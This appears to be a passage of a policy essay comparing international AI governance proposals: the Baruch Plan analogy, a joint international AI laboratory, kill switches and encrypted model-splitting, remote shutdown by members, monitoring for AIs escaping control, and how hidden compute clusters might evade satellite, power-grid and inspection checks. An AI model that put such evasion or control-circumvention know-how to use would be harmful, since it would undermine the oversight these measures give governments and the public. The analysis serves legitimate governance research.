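The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether controls or disarmament should come first. Baruch proposed that the system of control be working, with punishments in place, before the United States stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had the only bombs in the world. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three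 months, and would discuss controls separately. The United States would then have given up its bombs before it had any way to find out whether Stalin was building some.

They also disagreed about the veto. Baruch insisted that no great power should be able to veto a violator's punishment in the UN Security Council. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which is sympathetic to the Soviet side, points out that the authority would have decided by majority vote, and that the United States had the majority. Gromyko rejected the plan on 24 July. The next day the US Navy exploded an atomic bomb underwater at Bikini Atoll, in a test it had scheduled before the talks began.

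That December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council. According to Nuremberg Media's *Baruch Plan on Nuclear Arms Control Presented to UN* (2021), the commission stopped work in 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August, four years after the first American test. In 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, scientific advisers to the American government, had warned that the American lead would last no more than three or four years.

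Better diplomacy might not have saved the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he had little reason to stop while it was going well. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) calls the plan revolutionary and a failure, and both descriptions seem fair.

An agreement on AI would in one way be easier to negotiate than one on nuclear weapons was, because nobody has superintelligence yet. No country would keep a finished weapon while the others let inspectors in, and a ban on large training runs could begin everywhere on the same day. But a joint laboratory would need the methods of the leading companies, most of which are American. Baruch offered to share American nuclear secrets in stages, most of them only after countries had ratified the treaty. An American president would probably want to inspect Chinese data centres before handing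 over anything valuable, and China could object much as Gromyko did.

Negotiators in 1946 were also aware of the danger of nuclear weapons because they remembered Hiroshima. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that there is no similar consensus about the risks of AI. Rendall and colleagues expect proposals for an AI monopoly to meet some of the obstacles that stopped international control of atomic energy. They are more hopeful about joint safety research, which might succeed even if everything else failed. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

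### What members could take home

A country that obeys a ban must rely on inspectors to learn whether its rivals are cheating. If it belonged to a joint laboratory, its own scientists could also tell it how close anyone was to superintelligence, and it would have a share in any breakthrough. This should make it less afraid of being left behind. Membership might be even more attractive to a country like Brazil, which has no realistic chance of winning a race and would get no new technology from a simple ban.

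Those scientists would also learn things useful to a secret project at home. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for a supplier to Urenco, a uranium-enrichment company set up by the British, Dutch and West German governments. He took centrifuge designs home, and they helped Pakistan build its bomb. MAGIC would make its researchers promise not to do similar work after they left, but a Dutch or Singaporean court could do little about a scientist whose own government wanted the promise broken.

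Hausenloy and colleagues are too optimistic about secrecy. They say that the United States kept the nature of the Manhattan Project secret from 1942 to 1946, although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. It kept the secret from most Americans, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the project's main laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union still had to produce the plutonium, whereas a thief who stole a finished AI model would need only enough chips to run it.

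MAGIC's safety research could also be dangerous in the wrong hands. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a method that gets the same ability out of a smaller model, which might be easier to understand. Someone who stole the method could use it to make a large model much more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose checking research carefully before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

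Brundage suggests dividing up the project's best ideas so that no single person could leak them all. He worries that this might go too far, because a project that hides its work from its own staff will struggle to convince outsiders that it is behaving well. A joint laboratory can reassure its members only by letting them see what it is doing, but each additional person who sees the work could leak it.

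### The country with the building

The country hosting the laboratory would have the best chance of a breakout, because it could send in soldiers. Baruch proposed to guard against this by spreading dangerous nuclear plants around the world. He estimated that a country that seized one might still need 12 months to make a bomb, or less if it had prepared in secret, and other countries could use that time to respond. A country that seized a data centre with an advanced model already running might need no time at all.

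A small neutral host would be less tempted to try this, but it might not be able to supply the electricity. Singapore's average consumption is about 6.5 gigawatts, less than four times what OpenAI's hardware alone drew at the end of 2025. MAGIC could manage with much less power if nobody else was allowed to compete, but it would then depend even more on the ban working. Singapore would also have trouble defending the building against a superpower.

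MacAskill's design would put half of the project's computing power in the United States, because he doubts that Americans would accept anything else. To stop the Americans from taking over, the design would give all the founders access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt its models and split them up among the founders, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt one.

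These are sensible precautions, but they might not be enough. A host with engineers in the building could look for the kill switch and disconnect it before anyone noticed. Encryption protects a stored model much better than one in use. In 2024 Brundage wrote that the most secure parts of AI chips were too small to hold a full-sized model, so a project using those chips would have to leave a running model less well protected. MacAskill recommends splitting up the models only if it is technically feasible.

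### Who would control the controllers

If MAGIC worked, a few people would control the most powerful technology, and nobody else would be allowed to build anything to match it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could turn into a world government without anyone planning it. The project's board would decide what the AI was trained to value and whom it obeyed. If the AI quickly led to superintelligence, the board might be able to disarm every other country.

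MacAskill and Hadshar take this as a reason to involve several governments. If one of them became a dictatorship, the others could resist. They think a private company would be worse, because its AI might obey the chief executive. They also want the first agreement to be temporary, as Intelsat's was, and MacAskill's draft treaty calls for a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. That is a good idea as long as the people in charge are still willing to negotiate by then, since nobody could force them to if they controlled a superintelligence.

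The voting rules in MacAskill's plan show how hard it is to share power with a country that already has most of it. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions by itself, and the other eight founders would have 15 percent between them. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block any major decision, and together with the other founders it would have 67 percent of the votes, just enough to pass one.

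Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought all of the 23 percent set aside for later investors, and only shares with voting rights counted, the United States would have more than two-thirds of the votes on its own:

52 ÷ (100 − 23) ≈ 67.5%

The consent of the other founders would then be the only check on it, and the draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's note omits that requirement. The omission may be accidental, but ratifying the treaty without the requirement would be a very serious mistake.

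Secrecy also makes oversight harder. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) notes in a footnote that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman was not told about it while he was vice-president. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends internal auditors, a team that estimates the risk of catastrophe independently of the people managing it, and contingency plans in case insiders try to seize power. An auditor could warn the member governments, but those governments would still have to act on the warning.

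Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging Western projects would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Several competing companies can at least expose and restrain one another. The case for MAGIC is stronger if competition would make them all careless, since having several developers is no protection if any one of them could lose control of a superintelligence.

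Bostrom would rather leave AI to companies whose shares people and governments worldwide could buy. He doubts that those now in power would agree to an idealised global body, or that it would move fast enough, and he notes that no international organisation runs a leading AI project today. Foreign shareholders would have a reason to want the companies to succeed. But the companies would still be racing, and a share of the profits would do little to reassure a government that fears superintelligence.

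### A shared project that its members can switch off

*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes Multi-Sovereign MAIM as part of a larger plan, the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy. Under this plan, an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most of the world's advanced chips at a few sites and supervise the development of safe AI there. It would start with a strong executive like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four neighbours created in 1951 to manage industries they had recently used to fight each other.

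The organisation could punish a country that broke the rules by cutting off its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power. About 30 percent of the members could switch off the organisation's computers remotely, even if the rest objected. The data centres would be in remote places so that a country with suitable weapons could bomb them if the switches failed.

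This improves on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in some ways. Members would already have access to the project, so they would not need to threaten anyone to get inspectors in. A remote switch is also quicker than a cyberattack and much less likely to start a war than a missile. And a minority of members could use the switch to stop a dangerous project even if the majority voted to continue it.

But countries could also abuse a switch that is easy to use. In a group of nine, like MacAskill's founders, three countries would be enough to turn off the organisation's AI. Once hospitals and banks relied on it, those three could threaten to turn it off to get their way in a trade dispute. A higher threshold would make this harder, but would also make it harder to stop a project that had gone wrong. Only countries with long-range weapons could use the last resort, so New Zealand would need one of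 them to agree with it.

The organisation would also monitor everything its AI systems did in the outside world, to catch both misuse and AIs escaping control. This would give it a great deal of information about the governments and businesses that use its systems. The strategy would limit the organisation's own use of advanced AI and let member states appoint its leaders for fixed terms, but the states would have to notice an abuse before they could use the switch.

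The strategy relies on pressure to create the organisation. France, Britain and the European Union would form an early coalition and hint at how far other countries could go with advanced AI before the coalition intervened. It is hard to imagine Washington taking this seriously from Britain, whose nuclear submarines carry missiles from a stock shared with the United States.

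## Whether violations could be detected

A government cannot punish a treaty breach or sabotage a dangerous project without knowing about it, but the two approaches require different information. Inspectors enforcing a compute cap look for undeclared chips, or for declared chips doing forbidden work. A government that relies on sabotage has to judge how close a rival is to superintelligence, which satellite photographs cannot show.

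### Proof and warning

An accusation under a treaty has to convince other governments. American officials who believed that China was hiding a data centre might have to do this without revealing the agent who told them. But the treaty would also let them ask to visit the building, which could give them proof. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, points out that the parties could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

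A government considering sabotage only has to convince its own leaders, and it can use evidence it would never share. But its mistakes are more dangerous, because a missile strike on a harmless data centre could start a war, while an inspection would only waste a few days and annoy the owner.

Suppose that one of a rival's 100 large data centres houses a bid for superintelligence. Spies would recognise it nine times in ten, but would also wrongly suspect one in twenty of the others. They would raise about six alarms, and the chance that any one of them was real would be only about 15 percent:

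0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

The figures are invented, but searches for rare things often have this problem. Treaty inspectors could check all six alarms by visiting the buildings. A government without inspectors would have to wait for better evidence or risk attacking five harmless buildings.

Inspectors should also have more time. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that they would have two years to find a secret training run. A longer run wouldn't be worth starting, because someone who began later with better chips and methods would finish first. But this estimate assumes that a treaty has already slowed AI progress. At today's pace, the same calculation gives about four and a half months.

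### The dispute over observability

In an AI Frontiers essay on the "observability problem", Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments relying on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would often misjudge their rivals. Chips and data centres are the easiest things for spies to count, but they may not show how good a rival's AI is. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, after spending much less on it than American companies spent on their models, officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Analysts could also overestimate a rival. Arnold imagines Americans who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service.

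Like Abecassis, Arnold worries that progress could come too suddenly for rivals to react. The work is also scattered across at least a dozen American laboratories that are developing leading models, some of them at several sites. Spying can itself cause a crisis, because an agent who can report a laboratory's progress may also be able to steal its methods.

Arnold thinks China can monitor American AI development more easily than the United States can monitor China's, because American laboratories have poor security and spies can operate more freely in an open society. American analysts can learn something from the models that Chinese companies publish, but only what those companies were willing to release.

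Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold, as they do to RAND, that these dangers come from the race itself. They also hope that inspections and ways to verify chips' locations will eventually supplement espionage.

They are right that American spies would know just as little if nobody had proposed MAIM. But some policies depend on good intelligence more than others. A government that planned to attack at the last safe moment might not survive misjudging its rival's progress by six months, while one that followed Mazarr's advice to protect its data centres and keep pace with its rival probably would.

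### What would trigger an attack

Fully autonomous AI research, the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose, would be hard to detect from outside. The AIs doing this research could run in the same buildings and on the same chips as the ones that answer customers' questions.

New products wouldn't reveal much either. Leading laboratories use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and hold some back. By the time a government could study a released model, the laboratory might already have used it to help design its successor.

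Data centre size is a poor trigger because data centres are all growing. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If the United States and China agreed today to treat any site with four times the current record capacity as a bid for dominance, ordinary commercial growth at that rate would cross the threshold in 14 months.

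This leaves evidence from people, such as an engineer who defects or an intercepted call between executives. This evidence could be excellent, but a president might have only one report and little time to check it. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of an informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories.

Supporters of deterrence can answer that a government doesn't need one decisive event if it starts with mild measures. Hendrycks and Khoja see early, limited sabotage as a way to tell a rival that it has crossed a line. Tampering with a training run on thin evidence is less reckless than bombing a data centre. But a government that acts on thin evidence will often sabotage ordinary commercial projects, and a company whose harmless model keeps failing won't learn where the line is.

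The triggers for action under a compute-cap treaty are more mundane, such as an unregistered cluster, a missing shipment of chips or a guard who turns inspectors away. Officials could act on any of these without agreeing on how close anyone was to superintelligence.

### Six ways to check

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared data centres are doing what their owners say and that nobody has undeclared ones. The methods must also work against governments, not just companies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade them.

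| Method | What it can show | How ready it is | What it reveals to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply records | Who bought most chips, and where some went missing | In use, but incomplete for chips already sold | Customers and the size of their stocks |
| Satellite images and power data | Large sites and their approximate capacity | Satellites work now for large sites; power data needs a trusted source | Little from satellites, but a lot about the electricity grid from power data |
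| On-site inspection | How many chips are present, and whether they are off | Could start now | The building's layout and security, and possibly its models |
| Checks built into or attached to hardware | What the chips have been computing | Mostly designs and laboratory tests | Very little if the device is secure, possibly the model itself if not |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and people's intentions | Could start now | Anything the person knows |
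| National intelligence | Potentially any of the above | In use | Whatever the spies can find, including trade secrets |

### Following the chips

New chips are the easiest to track because few factories make them. Chips already sold are harder to track. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips in Epoch AI's data, analysts had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that analysts could trace many of the rest with further work, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

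Knowing who owns a chip is also different from knowing where it is. Epoch AI had matched only 15 percent of the chips to particular data centres, although it looked only for large ones.

Smuggled chips are especially hard to trace. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the estimate depends heavily on how many cases remain undiscovered. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) gave a proportionally wider range for 2024 alone, from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand.

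Ordinary trade statistics can expose a smuggling route. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But customs figures can't show which building the chips went to, and analysts published this finding in September 2026, many months after most of the shipments.

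NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that on 3 December Nvidia's chief executive acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken its advanced chips to China. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that Nvidia had deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop it alone. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that American lawmakers also worry about Chinese companies getting around the controls by using computing power remotely. A register could then correctly place a chip in Southeast Asia without showing that its user was in China.

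Many smuggled chips are probably in commercial data centres, and if China joined a treaty, it could order their owners to declare them. But American inspectors would have trouble checking the declaration because, as Barnett notes, smuggled chips may leave no formal records.

### Looking from outside

Nobody could hide the largest data centres. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the computing hardware at Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site at about 1,037 megawatts in November, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Almost all the electricity chips use turns into heat, so analysts can estimate a site's capacity from the cooling equipment in satellite images. Epoch AI says its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time.

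The owners provide some of the evidence. For Colossus 2, Epoch AI (2026) also used building plans, a chip count from Elon Musk and a stock-market filing. A secret military project would not publish any of these.

Even small errors in these estimates are large compared with the limits in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts that Chinese data centre at 81,000 H100-equivalents. The group's changelog, *AI data centers updates* (2026), gives the previous estimate as 89,000. The difference of 8,000 H100-equivalents is enough computing power to reach the treaty's training cap in less than four days. The full 81,000 could reach it in under nine hours, and no photograph would show that the training had taken place.

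Smaller sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think that satellites are reliable down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre of that size can fit into a fairly small building, but its cooling equipment would look odd there. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or supermarket's, and at 100 everything fits into a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one study of satellite images, in which a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. Intelligence agencies may well do better. But DeepSeek used only 2,048 chips to train the model on which it built R1, so some important projects are well below this limit.

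A hidden site at the 10,000-chip limit could reach the treaty's cap in one to three days, depending on how efficiently it used its chips, but would need between a year and a half and four years to repeat the Grok 4 training run. Satellites are therefore much better at finding a rival's attempt to build the largest models than at enforcing a low cap. This favors deterrence, though a government would still have to work out what the large sites were doing.

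Electricity data could reveal smaller sites. Parshall calculates that 16 H100 chips and their cooling would use about 26 kilowatts, the same as 20 American homes. They would use it day and night, while most businesses use much less when they are closed. Power companies already look for patterns like this. In British Columbia, where cannabis growers were behind much of the electricity theft, BC Hydro cut theft by more than 80 percent by comparing the electricity entering local lines with the amount on customers' meters. Parshall estimates that a typical illegal growing site used about as much power as a 16-chip cluster.

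A cluster would be harder to notice inside a business that already used a lot of electricity. Parshall estimates that 235,000 American sites could hide 16 chips in this way. However, a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 130 such clusters for two years, and inspectors would only have to find one. For a 95 percent chance of doing so, they would need roughly this many random visits:

3 × 235,000 ÷ 130 ≈ 5,400 over two years, or 2,700 a year

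The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, because inspectors accept a one-in-twenty chance of missing every cluster. The American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year, so this looks feasible. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 13 clusters, and finding one of them would take about 24,000 visits a year. A run at the treaty's cap of 10²⁴ would need one cluster, so inspectors would have to visit 95 percent of the sites, or more than 110,000 a year.

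These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a hidden cluster when they visit it. Even a 95 percent chance of detection would not always be enough. By Parshall's formula, the chance would have to be higher than that to deter someone who values success at 19 times the penalty.

The greater weakness is that Parshall's method works only if inspectors can trust the electricity data. The method could help the American government police American companies. But Chinese officials would have little reason to believe figures from American power companies, and the Pentagon would not want to give them a detailed map of the grid.

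### Inspectors and instruments

Scher and colleagues would begin by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. Inspectors on site can count chips, trace cables and confirm that machines are off. Barnett describes a last resort in which a state disconnects its chips and lets a rival's inspectors check that they stay disconnected.

Inspectors need to know whether any chips left on are training a new model or running an old one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. But that was in data centres with cooperative operators, and nobody had systematically tested the software against operators trying to disguise their work. Parshall cites a newer paper by Kimpson and colleagues, which found that a data centre's power use fluctuates differently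 during training than during ordinary use of a model.

Baker and colleagues describe three kinds of equipment that could check for violations more directly. Security features inside a chip could record what it did, network taps could copy the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure physical signs of activity, such as power use. Taps and sensors are attractive because engineers could add some versions to existing chips.

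Much of this equipment is still at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would record traffic between a data centre and the outside world. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip. This research is useful, but monitoring 100,000 chips would be much harder when their owner employs good engineers to fool the sensors.

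Meters inside the chips would take longer. The H100 already has counters that record how many operations it performs, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that secure features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so a government that started now would have them between 2032 and 2034. Any treaty signed much sooner would have to rely on human inspectors.

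Ansari argues that the equipment doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces. Nuclear inspectors already do this by putting seals on equipment. A broken seal gives them a reason to investigate even if they don't know what happened.

A company would also fear that a foreign tap could copy its model, and the inspecting government would fear that the company had rigged the tap. Baker and colleagues suggest small computing clusters that both sides would guard. These would analyse the recordings and report whether the recordings matched the company's declaration, without showing anyone the model or its code. The hardest part may be building a computer that American and Chinese intelligence agencies both trust.

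Inspections could also make sabotage easier, because an attacker could use a register of data centres' locations and cooling systems to choose targets. Governments might accept this risk for commercial sites, but Barnett expects that they may refuse to let rivals into military data centres. An honest government would then have no good way to prove that its bases contained no forbidden projects.

Restrictions on research would require much more intrusive checks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using AI to examine everything people send to AI models, and everything the models write, for signs of banned research. This would work well only if nearly all the relevant chips were monitored, since a small cluster can run a model. It would also mean checking the conversations of millions of people who had never trained a model in order to find a few violators.

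### People who know

A secret project needs people, and some of them may talk. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple, and they could start before the new equipment is ready. Even the 130 small clusters in Parshall's example would need one or two full-time technicians. Electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice something unusual.

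The project would also need good researchers, and Barnett thinks colleagues might notice if many of the best disappeared. Something similar happened in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov realised that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin. Leading AI companies already keep much of their research secret, so silence would be a weaker clue today.

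Whistleblowers would face different risks in the United States and China. An American engineer who reported a secret project to foreign inspectors might go to prison, but could probably find a newspaper willing to publish the story. A Chinese engineer would have fewer ways to make the information public and might fear for relatives. American negotiators would know that a treaty that relied heavily on whistleblowers would therefore probably reveal more about the United States than about China.

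Spies can look for violations without anyone's permission. Their findings are harder to use in a treaty dispute, because other countries may be unable to check them. But a treaty can make spying easier. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites and other technical means each used to check the other's compliance, and not to impede those checks by deliberate concealment. A government that relied only on threats would have no such promise from its rival.

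### How much could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even with all these methods combined, nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. That is small compared with the 1.7 million OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A secret project of that size would probably be behind the leaders while the race continues, but it could take the lead if a treaty stopped everyone else.

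A government relying on sabotage could usually ignore such a site as long as superintelligence seemed to require far more hardware. But better methods reduce the hardware needed. At the rates of improvement discussed earlier, a project that needs 100,000 chips today might need only 10,000 in one or two years, which is the smallest project that satellites can reliably detect.

The treaty would have one important advantage in detecting violations if governments successfully tracked all new chips. They would have to search for hidden chips only among those that existed when the treaty began, and a violator could not add new chips to a hidden stock. Under deterrence alone, companies would keep buying millions of chips, and intelligence agencies would have to keep finding out where they went.

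## What would stop a state from breaking out

Inspectors may find a secret project and still be unable to stop it. A government deciding whether to break out has to weigh what it could gain against the chances that others will stop it and that its own system will escape its control. A simple game shows how these considerations interact.

### A game for two states

In this illustration with invented scores, two states each decide whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 0. A state that builds superintelligence first scores 10, and its rival scores −10. If both race, each wins half the time. But any race, whether one state races or both do, also carries a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe that subtracts 100 from each state's score.

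A state that races while its rival holds back can expect to come out ahead:

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5

The table gives a state's expected score for each combination of choices, at a 5 percent and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe.

| State's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back, 5% risk | 0 | −14.5 |
| Race, 5% risk | 4.5 | −5 |
| Hold back, 10% risk | 0 | −19 |
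| Race, 10% risk | −1 | −10 |

At 5 percent, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both states therefore race and score −5, although both would have preferred 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A bare promise to hold back wouldn't help, because each state would gain by breaking it and would expect the other to break it too.

At 10 percent, a state that races alone expects to lose a point, so neither has a reason to race if it trusts the other to hold back. A state that expects its rival to race should still race, since −10 is better than −19. The switch comes when racing alone is worth exactly nothing, which happens when the chance of catastrophe, p, is 1 in 11, or about 9 percent:

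10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 0

Above that point, the outcome depends on how much the states trust each other. A state that puts the risk from the technology at 10 percent should hold back only if it is more than 90 percent sure that its rival is doing the same. At 20 percent, it needs to be only 40 percent sure. Leaders who fear the technology more therefore need less assurance from inspectors.

Leaders who think the risk is 5 percent need another reason to hold back. Suppose other countries may catch and stop a bid for superintelligence, and then impose a penalty worth 10 points, such as severe sanctions. If d is the chance that they succeed, cheating stops paying when

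4.5 × (1 − d) − 10 × d < 0

This means that d, the chance that governments find a secret project and stop it in time, has to exceed 31 percent. If they found 60 percent of secret projects and stopped half of those, they would fall just short. With a penalty of only 1 point, d would have to exceed 82 percent. With no penalty except the loss of the project, a state would still gain slightly by cheating even if governments stopped 99 bids in 100, because the game treats the project itself as free. Rehman and colleagues make this objection to sabotage.

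Leaders who fear superintelligence therefore need assurance that their rivals are holding back, which a ban with good inspections could supply, while leaders who don't fear it need to be deterred by a threat. Restraint is harder when rivals disagree about the risk. If one government puts it at 20 percent and the other at 5 percent, the second will race regardless. The first will then race too, although it thinks the race is a terrible idea, because it expects −20 from racing and −28 from holding back. Inspections alone would only confirm that its rival is racing. The first government would have to threaten the second or convince it that the danger is greater. Raising the second government's estimate from 5 to 10 percent would remove its reason to race while the first holds back.

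### What the game leaves out

The game gives the two states equal chances of winning, but American officials assume the United States is ahead. A state that expected a 90 percent chance of winning would score 2.6 from an open race at 5 percent risk, so it would prefer the race to a ban that everyone obeyed. At that risk, a state would prefer the race if it put its chance of winning above 76 percent. At 10 percent risk, even a state that was certain to win would prefer the ban.

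The game also assumes that a second competitor adds no danger. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Brundage argues that competition leads developers to neglect safety. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy that allowed it to relax its safeguards if others did. Suppose the risk is 5 percent when one state races and 20 percent when both do. Two racing states would then score −20 each, and a state facing a rival that won't stop would do better to give way and score −14.5. This is the game of chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will never stop, and a government might announce an enormous AI project partly for that reason.

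The 9 percent threshold also depends heavily on the invented scores. If a catastrophe subtracted 1,000 points instead of 100, which would be reasonable for human extinction, the threshold would fall to about 1 percent. If leaders cared mostly about staying in power for the next five years, the threshold might be much higher.

Real governments also choose more than once. They can slow down a little, see whether the rival does the same, and speed up again if it doesn't, which makes cooperation easier. But other facts make it harder: more than two governments are involved, companies do most of the work, and someone may mistake an ordinary data centre for a breakout. The game also gives mutual restraint a score of 0, which leaves out the loss of medicines that better AI might have discovered. Its numbers help show what drives a decision, but they can't predict what the US or China would do.

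### Promises about future power

A promise can also fail because the balance of power later changes. The political scientist James Fearon explained this in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War harms both sides, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. But they may not reach it if one side can't commit to keeping it later.

Suppose two countries dispute a province worth 100 points, and each would lose 10 points by fighting, whoever won. If they are evenly matched, each expects 40 from a war, so both would do better to split the province and take 50. Now suppose that by next year one of them will be strong enough to win nine wars in ten. It would then expect 80 from a war and would reject an even split. Its rival could hope to keep at most 20 next year, and may prefer to fight today for 40.

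A country about to build superintelligence is in the position of a rising power. It may sincerely promise to share the benefits, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it had superintelligence. A ban largely avoids this problem, because neither side becomes overwhelmingly stronger while both obey it, and each promises to keep doing something the other can check.

The problem returns if a state can break out faster than others can respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty runs this risk because it lets countries keep their AI chips. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to respond.

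Fearon himself doubts that AI would shift power as far as many people fear. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) wouldn't let a country safely disarm a nuclear rival. The attacker could never rehearse such a strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, vary its movements and disconnect important systems from networks. If Fearon is right, a country losing the race would keep its nuclear deterrent, so it would have less reason to start a war to avoid losing. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought its deterrent was about to become useless might still attack.

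### How each proposal would respond

| Proposal | Who decides that a state is breaking out | Response | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) | Each rival, using its own intelligence | Sabotage of the rival's choosing, up to missile strikes | No agreed procedure for starting or ending an attack |
| Declared prohibition | National prosecutors and courts | Prison and fines at home, diplomacy and sanctions abroad | A government can repeal or ignore its own law |
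| Compute-cap treaty | The United States and China jointly, or any member that decides to use force | Complaint, inspection and sanctions, then force as a last resort | Either of the two can block an official finding against itself |
| Single international developer | The members of the body | An end to chip sales and access to the body's AI | The host country can seize the laboratory |

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed enforcement procedure. A country that suspects a violation sends a complaint. The accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can call for an inspection, and the country must open the site within 24 hours. The Council can then demand more monitoring, require the violator to give up its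 chips, call for sanctions or recommend force.

Six days is very fast for diplomacy, but in the six days allowed for an explanation and access to the site, 100,000 H100s could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the treaty's limit for a single training run. Repeating the Grok 4 training run would take them about five months, though, so inspectors would have a good chance of interrupting an attempt to train a larger model. Whether six days is fast enough therefore depends on how much computing power it would take to train a superintelligence, which nobody knows.

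The bigger problem is that the American and Chinese vetoes on the Council also apply to inspections, so either country could block a visit to a suspected site of its own. The earlier draft in *If Anyone Builds It* required only a majority vote to approve an inspection. Both drafts also require the accused country to approve the inspectors, and allow at most 20 of these inspections a year in any one country.

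Using force doesn't require the Executive Council's approval. Under Article XII, any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying data centres. Except in an emergency, it must first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. On paper, the United States could therefore bomb a suspected data centre in China without China's consent, but would need that consent to inspect it. A refusal to allow the inspection would at least be a warning, and American officials would also have their own intelligence and everything the treaty's technical staff had collected. Still, a treaty meant to keep force as a last resort should make inspections easier than attacks.

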